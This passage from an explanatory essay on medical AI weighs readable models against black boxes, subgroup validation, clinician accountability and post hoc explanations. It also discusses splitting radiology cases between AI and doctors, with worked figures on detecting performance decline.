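If a readable model is less accurate than a black box, clinicians have to use it better to reach the same final accuracy. The invented clinicians from earlier give the right answer in 95% of cases when the AI is right and 40% when it is wrong. Their final accuracy is 90.6% with a 92% accurate black box and 89.5% with a 90% accurate readable model. To close that gap, they would have to give the right answer in about 51% of the cases the readable model gets wrong, instead of 40%. Explanations have rarely produced that kind of improvement in experiments, although most of those experiments tested explanations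 of opaque models.

Someone also has to read the model, as the researchers did when they found the asthma rule. Rudin describes another team that noticed its neural network was responding to the word "portable" on X-rays, which indicated the type of machine rather than the disease. The team found this fault, even though the network was not readable, because they were looking for faults. A doctor looking at a single X-ray would have had little chance of finding it.

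Developers and researchers therefore gain most from readability. Cinà and colleagues point out that it lets them discard a medically implausible model before paying for a trial, and shows them which patient characteristics to balance between the trial's groups.

Rudin considers a ban on black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. She also suggests a weaker rule that would require companies selling a black box to report how accurate readable alternatives are. The weaker rule seems better suited to medicine, because hospitals could see what they gain from the black box and nobody would have to decide for all of them whether two models perform equally well.

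### An average and one patient

Validation has its own weakness, because a good average can hide a group of patients for whom the system fails. Suppose a tool is right for 95% of 900 patients and 45% of another 100. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but on a yes-or-no question it is less accurate than a coin toss for the smaller group.

Developers can report results by group, but only for groups they have thought of, and small groups give imprecise results. If 20 of the 1,000 patients in a study have had a transplant and the tool is right for 12 of them, its accuracy in that group is 60%, with a margin of error of about 21 points either way.

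Drug trials have this problem too, since doctors often treat patients who are older or sicker than those in the trial. They combine the trial's result with what they know about the body. A doctor can do the same with AI if she knows what information the tool uses. Many kidney scores, for example, use creatinine, a waste product of muscle. A patient who has lost a lot of muscle can have a normal creatinine level even when their kidneys are failing, so the doctor should distrust a reassuring score. She needs to know that creatinine is an input, but not how much weight the model gives it.

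A doctor also benefits from knowing what the system leaves out. Janhonen and colleagues describe discharge software that could send home a patient who cannot walk on level ground, even though he lives up several flights of stairs. If the doctor knows that the software has no information about his home, she will ask him about it.

### Answering for a decision

Even if testing makes an output trustworthy, a clinician may have to defend acting on it. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* notes that clinicians bear the legal consequences of a wrong decision and understandably want some transparency in return. Janhonen and colleagues go further, arguing that if an algorithm is too complex for anyone to assess the factors behind its recommendation in a clinically reasonable time, the software has replaced the clinician's decision instead of supporting it, and responsibility becomes impossible to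 assign.

Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners, which few of them fully understand. This comparison works well for software that marks a fracture, because the doctor can look at the bone and give her own reasons, but less well for a predicted risk of death, where she has nothing to look at. If the prediction turns out to be wrong, she can still explain why she used it, how the tool had performed on similar patients and what else she considered. She cannot explain the error itself, and it would be unfair to expect that of her. The developer and the hospital should have to investigate it.

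*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximate explanations can improve users' working understanding of a system and help clinicians justify decisions they make with AI. Babic and colleagues disagree. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they call what users gain "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the black box better. An approximate explanation may still give the doctor something to check, but it is a weak defence of her decision, because the reasons it gives may have played no part in the output.

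Informed consent raises a different problem because the patient has to understand the choice. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* suggests that explaining an algorithm's mathematics may not meet the needs of patients or doctors. A patient deciding about surgery needs to know the alternatives, the risks and how certain the doctor is.

A doctor may also need to know what the system is designed to achieve. Durán and Jongsma discuss the worry that software could rank treatments by how long patients live, even when a particular patient would rather suffer less. They attribute this danger to the lack of choice, not to opacity, and suggest that the software should offer several suitable treatments for doctor and patient to discuss. The discussion will go better if the doctor knows that the software ranks treatments by survival time, which she can learn without understanding its calculations.

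The case for requiring explanations is stronger when a system distributes something scarce. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that fair procedures require explainability when AI helps to allocate medical resources. A patient who loses an intensive care bed to someone else can reasonably ask why, and the system's average accuracy does not explain that decision.

### Who needs which understanding?

Much of the dispute disappears once the tasks are divided among the people involved.

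| Person | What they need to understand | A problem this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What the model learned, and from which data | A network that responds to the word "portable" |
| Hospital evaluator | How the current version performs on local patients and equipment | Lower accuracy after the hospital buys a new scanner |
| Clinician | What the output predicts, what information it uses, and for whom it is unreliable | A reassuring kidney score in a patient with little muscle |
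| Patient | The options, their risks and the aim behind a recommendation | A ranking that puts longer life ahead of less pain |

Only the developer needs detailed knowledge of the mechanism, though an evaluator should at least read the list of inputs. This division of labor works only if each person does their job. A small clinic may have no evaluator, and its doctors cannot make up for that by reading explanations between patients. They would need a regional body or a larger hospital to test the tool for them.

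Bjelogrlic and colleagues also found that participants in the Geneva workshops required more transparency as the perceived risk rose, from tools that only inform people to tools that recommend treatment. A technical briefing of up to 20 minutes on explanation methods did not substantially change their requirements. They considered human review of automated decisions the most critical item, and 84% of them rated it critical.

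### Giving the AI its own cases

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol would give up some of that review. In July 2025 they published an editorial in *Radiology* that called for "role separation", as Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that because radiologists both over-rely and under-rely on AI assistance, radiologists and AI should be responsible for different cases or steps. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes one version, in which the hospital sorts images by complexity and clarity. AI handles some, radiologists handle others, and the two work together on the rest.

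This spares the radiologist a difficult task, because she cannot over-rely or under-rely on an output she never sees, and she needs no explanation of it. But she can still rely too much or too little on the AI when they read images together. If the hospital reserves joint reading for images on which neither is clearly better alone, the AI will be wrong more often on those images than on others, and she will need to understand its limits more than before.

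The hospital takes over the rest of the work. It has to decide which images the AI may handle alone, and it has to answer to patients whose images no doctor has seen. It also has to notice when the system gets worse, which is hard. Suppose the AI reads 8,000 X-rays a year alone and makes errors on 1% of them, until a software update doubles the rate, adding 80 errors a year. If radiologists recheck a random 5%, they will find about four errors in a normal year and about eight in a year after the update. But chance alone would produce eight or more in about one normal year in 20, so the hospital could easily mistake a real decline for chance variation.

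*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) reports that most studies test algorithms in isolation rather than in use by radiologists. This is a serious gap in the evidence for decision support, but an isolated test is the right kind for images that the AI would read alone, provided the test uses images that the hospital's sorting rule would send to the AI. The Swedish mammography trial is less relevant here because a radiologist still read every examination.

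In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Rajpurkar has suggested that independent certification bodies could help judge such systems. He is waiting for general systems that can competently manage the range of tasks a senior medical resident handles, and said in the interview, "We're not there yet." Certification would spare small hospitals much of the initial testing, but it could not show how the system performs on their own scanners after the next update. A hospital that cannot recheck a large enough sample should therefore have a radiologist read every image.
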